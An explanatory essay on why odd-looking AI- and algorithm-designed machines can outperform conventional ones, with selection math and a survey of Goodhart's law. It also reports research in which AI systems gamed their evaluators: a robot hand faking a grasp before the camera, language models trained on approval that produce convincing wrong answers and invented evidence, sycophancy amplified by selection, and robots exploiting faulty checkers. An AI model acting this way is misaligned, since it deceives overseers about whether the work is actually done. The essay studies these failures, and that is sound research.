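| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.49 (5) | 8.18 (5) | 27.85 (7) | 17.81 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.17 (4) | 5.38 (2) | 2.96 (3) | 36.18 (3) |
| o3 | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 29.27 (8) | 20.03 (2) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.75 (6) | 1.61 (6) | 5.43 (6) | 3.90 (6) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 4.34 (3) | 0.31 (3) | 21.80 (5) | 13.25 (5) |
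| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 (7) | 0.98 (7) | 0.27 (3) | 16.94 (3) |
| Kimi K2 | 7.18 (6) | 5.29 (2) | 6.74 (1) | 0.39 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 3.87 (8) | 5.35 (1) | 5.67 (8) | 3.75 (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.59 (8) | none valid | 1.55 (4) | 0.47 (1) |

The revisions made some machines much better and others much worse. Claude Opus 4's three vehicles went from barely moving to travelling further than any other model's average, while Doubao's three catapults almost stopped throwing. On the movement task, seven of the nine averages fell.

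The means also overstate the benefit of revision, because they leave out machines that revision made invalid. Claude Opus 4 began with four valid catapults and ended with two. Those two improved, with a mean of 5.38 compared with a best throw of 4.36 among the original four. But if the two lost machines count as zero, the average over all four drops from 4.17 to 2.69. One of GPT-5's eight valid catapults threw farther after revision, and the other seven became invalid.

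The samples are too small to put much trust in the results for any single model. When the researchers repeated the throwing task with a simpler procedure, in which one agent designed the whole machine at once, some of the results went the other way. Gemini's mean rose from 6.13 to 8.10 over three machines, and Doubao's rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.61 over six. Seven of the nine models improved on average under that procedure, although Claude Opus 4 lost both of its valid machines. The two experiments suggest that the effect of an untested revision was hard to predict, even for one model on one task. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

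The criticism itself seems to have been part of the problem, at least for o3. When the researchers removed the inspecting agent from the throwing task but kept the untested revision, Gemini's mean fell from 8.18 to 5.67, which suggests that its criticisms had been useful, while o3's rose from 0 to 3.08. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis can lead the revising agent to change a part that was working.

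Revision became more dependable once the agents could see what their machines had done. After a further stage with simulation results, Gemini's mean throw rose from 8.18 to 15.73, with five machines still valid. When the researchers supplied only the score at that stage, the mean reached 9.68. The boulder's recorded path can help the designer work out why a catapult throws badly, which is hard to tell from a low score alone.

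## Why awkward-looking machines can perform well

A still picture can hide both a machine's strengths and its faults. Engineers have built quite a few devices that look wrong, even to specialists, but do better in tests than tidier rivals. Many come from automatic searches, in which a computer proposes designs, simulates each one and keeps those that score well. Nobody screens the designs for looks, so the winners include shapes that a person would have rejected at the drawing stage.

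### A wheel with no rim

A wheg, short for wheel-leg, is a wheel with spokes but no rim. It looks broken, but robot builders use it for climbing.

Suppose an ordinary driven wheel of radius r meets a step of height s and begins to lift off the ground. It now touches only the edge of the step. The load on the wheel points straight down, so the edge has to push straight up, but without friction it could only push towards the hub. If the other wheels give no help, the coefficient of friction (the grip along a surface divided by the force pressing on it) must be at least

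tan φ, where cos φ = 1 − s/r.

For a step half as high as the wheel's radius, φ is 60 degrees and the coefficient of friction has to reach 1.73, well beyond what a tyre on a smooth board usually provides. A spoke whose tip lands on top of the step presses on a level surface, so it needs about the same torque as the wheel but hardly any grip. Someone looking at a drawing can see that the rim is missing, but has to imagine how the spoke lands on the step.

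In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots for obstacle courses, then built the ones that passed in simulation. Some of the robots that crossed the real courses moved on whegs (wheel-legs).

### An antenna that had to lose its symmetry

In 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across and carrying two small antennas. Engineers at New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory, which had the antenna contract, used conventional methods and produced a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound in a regular spiral round one axis.

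Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the rival that they developed independently with genetic algorithms. Such a program keeps a population of designs, drops the poor ones, and makes new ones by combining and altering the rest. In one version each design was a list of commands, such as "turn 30 degrees" or "go forward one centimetre, laying wire". The commands built one arm, and the software added three copies of it at right angles round the axis. A simulator then gave the antenna a score, the lower the better:

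F = (reflected signal) × (shortfall in gain) × (number of weak directions).

Gain compares an antenna's signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The mission required a signal at least as strong as the ideal antenna's in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the axis. Its limits on reflected power work out to 0.8 per cent when transmitting and 4 per cent when receiving.

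Because no workshop bends wire perfectly, the software scored each design d several times, with small random errors δₖ in the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result:

score(d) = maxₖ F(d + δₖ).

The winning antenna had crooked, branching arms, and Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers were unlikely to produce anything like it. It met the requirements in a test chamber, except for slightly high reflection, which the team attributed to the test equipment.

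Then NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, and the antenna also had to work within 40 degrees of its axis, including straight along it. A four-armed antenna of this type sends nothing in that direction. Only the sideways part of the current in each arm radiates along the axis. If v stands for that part in one arm and R for a quarter turn, the total is

v + Rv + R²v + R³v = 0,

since each arm cancels the one opposite. No amount of further evolution could have removed this gap while the arms stayed identical. The symmetry had come from the engineers, who chose it on the basis of their experience with wire antennas, and it had been harmless under the old requirements.

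Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team changed the search to a single arm, ruled out branches because they were hard to make accurately, and had a new antenna within a month. The antenna, one bent wire with no symmetry, passed its chamber tests and flew on the mission, becoming the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

On a mock-up of the satellite, two helices reached 38 per cent efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. An evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. It needed no phasing circuit, which feeds the wires of a helix out of step so that the radio wave rotates as it travels. The bends in the evolved antenna's wire both make the wave rotate and radiate the signal.

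Some of the evolved design's advantage in efficiency comes from a difference in aims. The laboratory had aimed for a strong signal at 75 to 90 degrees from the axis, which the mission's managers wanted but did not require.

### Brackets that look like bone

Engineers joining two sets of bolt holes often start with two flat plates and some ribs. Two NASA engineers started this way when designing a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne instrument for studying planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram optical assembly through the shock of a parachute opening, at ten times the force of gravity, and weigh about 0.2 kilograms. Its lowest natural frequency had to exceed 100 hertz, or the instrument's cooler might make it vibrate.

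In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, McClelland (2022) compares the engineers' drafts with the output of a commercial design program. The first draft was too heavy. The second had pockets cut into it to save weight, and the third had better-placed pockets. The fourth had a radically different shape and met the requirements, but no workshop could readily make it. According to NASA's slides on the project, the engineers had no manufacturable design that met the mass target after two days.

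One engineer spent about half an hour giving the program the bolt holes, the loads, and the spaces that had to stay clear for light. The program then ran for about an hour. Its main method is topology optimisation, which calculates the stress throughout a piece of material, removes the parts that carry little stress, and repeats.

| Design | Lowest natural frequency per kilogram of bracket | Highest stress |
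|---|---|---|
| Third human draft | 240 Hz/kg | (baseline) |
| Program's design for milling | 740 Hz/kg | 7 times lower |
| Program's design for 3D printing | 885 Hz/kg | 9 times lower |

The difference in stiffness may be larger than it looks. A part's natural frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/m),

where k is its stiffness and m the mass that moves. Of two brackets with the same weight and load, one that vibrates three times as fast is nine times as stiff.

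The bony look follows from how material resists bending. The bending stiffness of a round bar grows with the fourth power of its radius, while its weight grows with the square. Drilling out a core half as wide as the bar removes a quarter of the weight but only a sixteenth of the stiffness, because material near the centre adds little stiffness. A flat plate usually contains a lot of such material. Plates and ribs are popular because they are easy to draw, analyse and mill, which helps the maker but does not improve the part's performance. That ease also matters less than it did, since McClelland found, to some surprise, that workshops could readily mill the program's curved shapes.

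McClelland told NASA that the parts "look somewhat alien and weird" but make sense "once you see them in function". An observer who knows where the loads enter and leave can follow them along the branches. The same process merged seven parts of another instrument's optical bench into one. The result looked stranger, but it eliminated the joints between the parts, any of which might have failed.

McClelland's team built four versions of the program's brackets but none of the human-designed ones, so the figures for the human designs are calculated. The stiffness calculations are reliable, because the three brackets that went through vibration tests came within 3 per cent of their predicted frequencies. The strength calculations were less reliable. The brackets generally withstood loads more than 200 per cent above the predicted ones, and the milled bracket proved stronger than the printed ones,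 although the simulation had predicted the opposite. McClelland suspects that the data on the printed metals were less accurate.

Human judgement still played a part. "Human intuition knows what looks right," McClelland told Popular Science, adding that the algorithm can make structures too thin. People can judge thinness fairly well because it is a single, visible quantity.

### Radio chips like QR codes

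Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, satellites and car radars. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers usually design the chips' metal structures by choosing an arrangement of familiar elements and then adjusting the dimensions. *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* argues that starting from fixed templates limits the designs they can reach.

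In 2024 a group from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed chips without the templates. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes how they used a neural network to predict how a structure would behave and an evolutionary algorithm to vary the structures. They had a handful of the designs made, and these worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, told The Engineer. According to Boing Boing, Sengupta has since written that one amplifier looked more like a QR code than the usual symmetrical structures, and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

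*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a simpler search by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Their program divides up to seven layers of metal into small pixels and starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at random, simulates the whole circuit after each change, and keeps only the changes that improve performance. A factory has made the resulting chips using its standard process. The power amplifiers, which work at the frequencies of car radar, exceeded 30 per cent efficiency. Gruet gives no figure for a comparable human design, so the size of the advantage is less clear than for the bracket. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says they go beyond anything his own traditional designs could do, but he cannot explain why.

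One component in these chips has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, as many as there are ways to fill a grid of 1,076 pixels with metal or gaps. If the left half of such a grid had to mirror the right, only 538 pixels could be chosen freely. That would leave about 10¹⁶² layouts, or one in every 10¹⁶² of the total. A search that tests only performance will therefore almost certainly produce an untidy layout, whether or not the untidiness improves performance.

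Chenna and Hashemi's low-noise amplifier, which strengthens faint incoming signals, looks wrong for another reason. Each of its stages breaks textbook rules, yet together they reach a performance that conventional designs have not. Nobody has explained this particular circuit, but stages that look bad separately can work well together because their gains multiply. Suppose the first stage amplifies the low, middle and high parts of a frequency band by 4, 2 and 1, and the second by 1, 2 and 4. An engineer checking either stage alone would find it badly uneven, but the pair amplifies the whole band by 4.

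### Three kinds of awkward winner

An awkward-looking design can win because it is better, because the test happened to suit it, or because its score comes from exploiting a flaw in the test or simulator rather than from doing the intended job. Two checks, done in order, distinguish these explanations.

| Kind of winner | Build it and repeat the original test | Vary the conditions over the range expected in use |
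|---|---|---|
| Real advantage | It does the job and beats the rival | It still beats the rival |
| Advantage only in the tested conditions | It does the job and beats the rival | It loses its lead or stops working |
| Exploit | It fails, or scores well without doing the job | Not needed |

The single-armed antenna comes close to the standard for a real advantage, because it met the revised requirements in a test chamber before it flew. The four-armed antenna had an advantage only in the tested conditions. It met the requirements for the first orbit but became unacceptable when the orbit changed. The search had included random errors in angles and wire thickness to guard against manufacturing faults. These errors also tended to make the antennas work over a broader range of frequencies, but they gave no protection against a need to transmit in a new direction.

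RoboBuilder reports a case in which a design exploited a flaw in the simulator. An agent's robot crossed a row of bumps in simulation on spoked wheels, similar to whegs, but on the real course the wheels spun against a ridge. The simulator had set the friction between hard plastic and the bumps at 0.39. When the agent lowered it to 0.30, the simulated robot failed in the same way as the real one. A machine can also fail its first physical test because of a loose part or an assembly mistake. But if correcting one suspected flaw in the simulator alone makes the simulated machine fail as the real one did, that flaw is the likelier explanation.

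The same machine can fall into different categories on different measures. The printed bracket was predicted to be stiffer and stronger than the milled one. It was stiffer in vibration tests, but no stronger under load. If the strength prediction was wrong because of inaccurate data on the metal, the predicted advantage counts as an exploit, even though nobody set out to cheat.

For the radio chips, the second check matters most. Engineers who don't understand why a circuit works can't calculate where it will stop working, so they have to measure. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports such measurements for an amplifier with a pixelated layout found by neural networks and a genetic algorithm. From 1.9 to 2.5 gigahertz, its peak efficiency stayed between 51 and 63 per cent, and its efficiency at a quarter of full power stayed between 48 and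 54 per cent. Its output of about 25 watts varied by only about 7 per cent either way. A single measurement at the best frequency would not have shown whether the design worked at others.

Both checks also depend on the rival design. A design made in a hurry or for a different purpose is easy to beat, so the rival should have the same requirements and comparable effort behind it. NASA's bracket is a good comparison in this respect, since the human engineers worked longer than the program did. The helix is a weaker comparison because it had a different target.

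### The odd designs that nobody reports

These cases are successes selected from many candidates, so they don't show that odd designs are better or that an engineer should favour the strangest candidate. Lohn and colleagues built only the two best antennas from their searches. One search held 50 designs at a time and replaced half of them in each generation, for up to 100 generations, so a single run could go through about 2,500 designs. Most of the rejects presumably looked as strange as the winner. Lohn and colleagues wanted a working antenna and did not collect statistics across runs, which was sensible for a space mission but leaves the failure rate unknown.

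News coverage can make odd designs seem more likely to work than they are. Suppose engineers test 10,000 odd designs, of which 1 per cent work, and 1,000 conventional ones, of which 30 per cent work. That gives 100 odd successes and 300 conventional ones. If the news covers half of the odd successes but only one in fifty of the conventional ones, the public hears of 50 odd successes and 6 conventional ones. Nearly nine in ten reported successes are odd, although a conventional design was 30 times as likely to work. The bias is hard to measure in practice because rejected designs seldom appear in print. McClelland reports similar gains for 20 other parts, which is much better evidence than one success but still leaves out the candidates that the software discarded.

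Searching is still worthwhile, because each failed candidate uses only a little computing time, and a search can discard thousands of bad antennas and still succeed by finding one good one. But because of the bias, a person looking at an odd, untested design should not expect it to perform as well as the famous ones.

Some of what looks odd in a winning design may be clutter that didn't help it win. The commands that built the first ST5 antenna include runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have been enough, and the median robot that passed in RoboBuilder had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing robot with the fewest for the same task. An engineer can check for clutter by simplifying the design and testing it again.

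In RoboBuilder, Nehme and colleagues counted failures as well as successes. Four AI agents each produced one final design for each of ten obstacles at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 120 designs. Of these, 87 ran on wheels, 8 ran on treads, and the other 25 used legs, rotors or arms. The wheeled robots passed 79 per cent of their tasks in simulation, and the 25 unusual ones passed 44 per cent.

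The gap does not prove that legs and arms are worse, because the agents tended to use them where the obstacle demanded it. Suppose that every robot had a 95 per cent chance of passing an easy task and a 30 per cent chance of passing a hard one. If three quarters of the wheeled robots but only about a fifth of the unusual ones faced easy tasks, the pass rates would be about 79 and 44 per cent, even with no difference between the types. A fair comparison would have each agent design both a wheeled and an unwheeled robot for the same obstacle, but the agents in RoboBuilder were free to choose.

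## How choosing by appearance comes apart from performance

A designer with a hundred candidates and time to build one may build the one that looks best. How much performance the designer loses by doing so depends on how closely appearance tracks performance, how many candidates there are, and what the most attractive designs are like. In the simplest case, a short calculation shows that choosing by eye is reasonable.

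### Picking the best-looking of many

Suppose each design has one number for its looks, L, and another for its performance in a test, P. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average design has 0 on each. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

P = rL + √(1 − r²) · e,

where e stands for whatever affects performance but not looks. It is also standard normal, and it is independent of L. Someone who picks the best-looking of n designs selects for a high L but not for a high e, which averages zero whichever design wins. The expected performance of the winner is therefore

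E[P] = r · mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Someone who tested all n designs and kept the best would get mₙ itself. The table uses r = 0.5, somewhat below the 0.64 that people reached on block towers, and gives results in standard deviations above the average design.

| Designs to choose from | Best by test | Best by looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
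| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

On these assumptions, choosing by looks still helps, more so when there are more designs to choose from, but it captures only half the gain that testing would. Because mₙ grows so slowly, a designer would have to look at nearly 600 designs to do as well as someone who tested ten. Looking takes little effort, though, and the two methods work well together. A designer who tests only the ten best-looking of 100 designs can expect a winner at about 2.2, compared with 2.51 from testing all 100.

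The best-looking design will usually perform worse than its appearance suggests. The best-looking of 100 designs looks 2.51 standard deviations better than average but should perform only 1.25 standard deviations better, and it has about an 8 per cent chance of performing worse than average.

Choosing designs by appearance also makes appearance seem less useful than it is. Among the best-looking 1 per cent of designs, appearance varies so little that its correlation with performance drops from 0.5 to about 0.18. A firm that studied only the machines it built might conclude that appearance hardly matters, even though choosing by appearance had raised their average performance.

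### When more choice makes the result worse

The normal case is kind to the designer because better looks go with better performance all the way up. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that does not assume this. They study AI systems that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N, but the mathematics is the same for machines. If u is the share of designs that look worse than a given one, and Q(u) is the average performance of designs at that rank, then the expected performance of the best-looking of N is

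V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is a weight that concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 candidates, about half of the weight is on the top 1 per cent of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, that is, only if better-looking designs perform worse on average over some part of the ranking.

It doesn't take many bad designs to produce such a stretch. Suppose that one design in 100 is a showpiece, which looks five standard deviations better than average and performs two standard deviations worse. The other 99 follow the earlier rule with r = 0.5. A showpiece wins whenever the field contains one, so the expected performance of the winner is

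0.99ⁿ · r · mₙ − 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Designs to choose from | Chance that the field contains a showpiece | Expected performance of the best-looking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.81 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −2.00 |

This designer does best when choosing from about ten designs. With a hundred, picking at random would be better. The problem is hard to see in the correlation between looks and performance, which is 0.35 over all the designs and would seem to justify choosing by eye. A trial run would probably miss it too, since 20 designs drawn at random contain no showpiece 82 per cent of the time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. A judge who has done well picking from ten designs may therefore do badly picking from a thousand.

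### Goodhart's law applied to machines

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure of this kind is a proxy, a quantity used in place of another that is harder to observe, as looks are when they stand in for performance. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the saying covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

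The disappointing winner among 100 normal designs is a regressional case. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise it, and this happens with any imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In the normal case, that means multiplying a design's looks by r to get its expected performance. This lowers the designer's expectations of the winner, but it can change the choice only if looks are more informative about some designs than others. For example, a familiar kind of pump that looks two standard deviations better than average, with r = 0.8, has an expected performance of 1.6. A novel pump that looks better, at 2.5, but with r = 0.5, has an expected performance of 1.25.

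Extremal effects occur when selection reaches designs outside the range in which the proxy worked. Consider the thickness of a catapult's arm. Thin arms snap, so among flimsy catapults the stouter arm usually throws farther. Once the arm is strong enough, extra wood only adds weight. If a uniform arm of mass M turns about one end and carries a boulder of mass m at the other, the boulder's share of their kinetic energy at release is

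m / (m + M/3).

The boulder gets three quarters of the energy if the arm weighs the same as it does, but only one eleventh if the arm is thirty times as heavy. Range on level ground is proportional to the square of the release speed, so with the same total energy and release angle, the second catapult throws about an eighth as far. An observer who had learned from flimsy catapults would still prefer the one with the heavier arm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of such errors: the observer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or the rule itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

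In causal cases, someone changes the proxy, or changes the system that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a model of wind speeds used to site windmills, which may be perfectly accurate until someone builds many windmills in one area and slows the wind there. In a simpler case, a careful workshop may both align its axles and sand its frames, so machines that look well finished tend to run well. Sanding the frame of a badly aligned machine improves its appearance but doesn't align the axle.

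A small extension of the selection formula shows when such alterations do harm. Suppose designers decorate their machines by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have nothing to do with quality. Each unit of decoration improves the looks by one unit and costs c units of performance, perhaps through added weight. The best-looking machine then has an expected performance, relative to the average machine, of

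E[P] = (r − c) · mₙ / √2.

With r = 0.5 and 100 designs, this is 0.89 if decoration doesn't affect performance, zero if c is 0.5, and −0.89 if c is 1. Decoration that has no effect on performance makes a machine's looks less informative, and decoration that reduces performance can make better-looking machines perform worse on average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses how being informative can make a language model's answer both long and good. A model that scores answers may then learn to favour length, in which case selecting by its scores produces longer answers that are no better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a study by Wahi in which a change to a model's instructions raised a measure of how well its stated reasons matched the desired ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The increase came from mimicking the vocabulary of the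 desired reasons, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

Adversarial effects involve a second party with aims of its own. Suppose a buyer chooses winches by inspecting them, and a supplier who knows this wants to win the order cheaply. The supplier can move steel from the hidden shaft to the visible frame. Among the winches on offer, a heavy frame may now be a sign of a weak shaft. The more strongly the buyer favors solid looks, the more likely this supplier is to get the order. This can happen even if the supplier doesn't understand why the design sells. If buyers keep rewarding heavy frames, firms that happen to build that way will get the orders, and the others will have to copy them or go out of business.

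### Which errors are harmless

An inaccurate proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest case, in which a judge overrates every design by the same amount, so the ranking and the choice stay correct. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of selecting more strongly by the proxy when errors do change the ranking. True quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or keep declining.

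Which of these happens depends largely on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues work out the limits for proxies that equal the true value plus an error, where the true value has an upper bound. In the first three rows of the table, the error is independent of the true value.

| Errors in judging designs | Performance of the winner as the field grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible |
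| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Levels off above average but below the best possible |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for poor designs | Can end below the average |

A design may look extremely attractive because it is good and the judge overrated it somewhat, or because it is mediocre and the judge overrated it slightly more. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times rarer than an error of 10, so the first explanation is much more likely. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 11 is only about 1.4 times rarer, so an extreme rating is almost no evidence of quality.

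The last row may be the most relevant to machines. A sound design probably looks fairly sound to most people, but a faulty one can look very bad or very good, depending on whether the fault is visible. If that is right, people misjudge poor designs by more than good ones, and poor designs will fill the top of a long ranking. Gui and colleagues simulated such errors and found that selecting by the proxy could do worse than picking at random. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ordered pairs of candidates correctly 83 per cent of the time.

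Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true quality. They prove that when quality and error are both normal and quality varies more than error, the quality of the selected items keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though its correlation with the proxy among those items shrinks to zero. They call this benign. The correlation of 0.18 among the best-looking 1 per cent is an early stage of the same shrinkage. Their condition guarantees that quality and the proxy are positively correlated overall. Decoration with c = 1 violates this condition, because the error then varies more than the performance.

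Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a harmful case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest. As selection gets stricter in this case, expected quality falls to its minimum. The earlier *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, the proxy and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

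Another way to stay safe is to limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy carrying only a little information about the true objective can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A sufficiently capable optimiser using the same proxy causes a catastrophe. The designer facing showpieces had a mild version of this problem, getting a good result from ten candidates but a terrible one from a thousand.

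Gui and colleagues looked for these failures in public sets of AI answers to problems in mathematics, science, programming and other fields, using 32 answers per question and several learned scoring models. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them occurred in programming. This is reassuring for searches of moderate size, but 32 answers per question are too few to reveal a fault that affects one answer in a thousand.

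Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated robot that considered up to 75 short sequences of movements at each step. A checking program predicted the result of each sequence, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted mixture of progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions. Over 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent with the faulty checkers, compared with 49.8 per cent with a perfect one. The faulty checkers therefore captured about half of the available gain, which is about what the simple formula would predict for a mediocre judge.

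In some cases, the trend was the reverse of the average. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50 per cent with five candidates to 10 per cent with 75. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect, so it is weak evidence by itself. A more careful comparison used the same saved situations for each number of candidates. The number of times the robot chose an unsafe movement that the checker had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

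Khattar and colleagues also tried a remedy that designers could copy. The robot picked at random among the candidate movements, favoring those with higher scores, so that one overrated movement could not determine the choice. At the best settings, this raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points for two of the three kinds of error and by about one point for the third.

### Training AI on human approval

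In the cases so far, the judge chooses from existing designs. An AI system trained on people's approval, however, keeps producing new behaviour that resembles what people approved of before. If there is a way to look good without being good, training may produce it even when no ordinary candidate would have had it.

The best-known example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people without special expertise compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game. A program learned a reward function, meaning a rule for scoring behaviour, that explained their choices, and the agent trained to increase that score. This worked well for tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to specify. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,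 which took less than an hour of a person's time. The backflip was more elegant than one trained on a reward function the researchers had spent two hours writing.

In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators saw a flat image from one viewpoint and could not tell how far away the hand was. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI concluded that such a system is only as good as its evaluators' intuition about "what behaviors look correct".

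In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on the evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, was developed from Christiano and colleagues' method and is used to train chatbots. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. In the table, the "general" reward came from chatbot users' preferences, and the "specific" reward came from people's judgements of answers to questions about long passages.

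| Task | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluations that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests on them, so they had not become careless. The faulty programs had become harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluators thought of. Wrong answers to the reading questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

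Later work has weakened the case for blaming human feedback in general. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference. The program that scored answers to reading questions was not given the passage, so it could reward only plausibility, not correctness. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When Chandna and colleagues gave both programs the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

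They repeated only the version with the general reward, and they did not rerun the human evaluations. When they kept the other changes but again hid the passage from the scoring program and shortened it for the model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full text clearly mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Both positions fit the explanation that training can improve only persuasion when the judge can't see what makes an answer right and the model can't work out the right answer. A person who judges a machine only by its exterior puts its designer under similar pressure, although a designer who knows how to make the machine work has less reason to fake it.

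A 2026 analysis makes it possible to predict which way approval will push. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an output with the unwanted feature and 0 for any other, and let U be the share of outputs that score no higher. Picking the highest-scoring of N outputs then changes the frequency of the feature by

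N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance over the original outputs. Put simply, selection spreads a feature that is over-represented among the top scorers. For machines, g could mark a hidden fault, and choosing by looks would make it more common only if the faulty designs were over-represented among the most attractive ones.

Shapira and colleagues checked this by giving publicly available scoring models 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting more strongly for high scores made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The effect of training on approval therefore varied by question, and a sample of scored answers was enough to predict its direction.

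Evidence about physical tasks is also starting to appear. Khattar and colleagues describe two other robot studies from 2026. Luo and colleagues trained robots to score well with a program that judged success from images, and the robots more often acted on the wrong object, because the program had scored some of those failures above real successes. Bakshi and Bose found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences could cut performance on the real task by up to 76 per cent. Both studies show the same problem as the robotic hand, with a program in place of the human viewer.

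### Proxies do not chain

Collecting human ratings is slow, so researchers often have a model do the rating and check it against people. A correlation between the model's ratings and people's doesn't show that the model is fairly good at judging performance, even when people are.

Suppose a model judge correlates 0.8 with people's ratings, and people's ratings correlate 0.5 with performance. On a standard scale, one can write the judge's rating as 0.8 times the human rating plus 0.6 times something unrelated to it, and performance as 0.5 times the human rating plus 0.87 times something else unrelated to it. The judge's correlation with performance is then

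0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.87 × ρ = 0.40 + 0.52ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two leftover parts. Nothing in the first two correlations restricts ρ, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The judge's correlation with performance can therefore lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. For someone who lets the judge pick from 100 designs, and if everything is normal, the expected result ranges from 0.30 standard deviations below average to 2.31 above.

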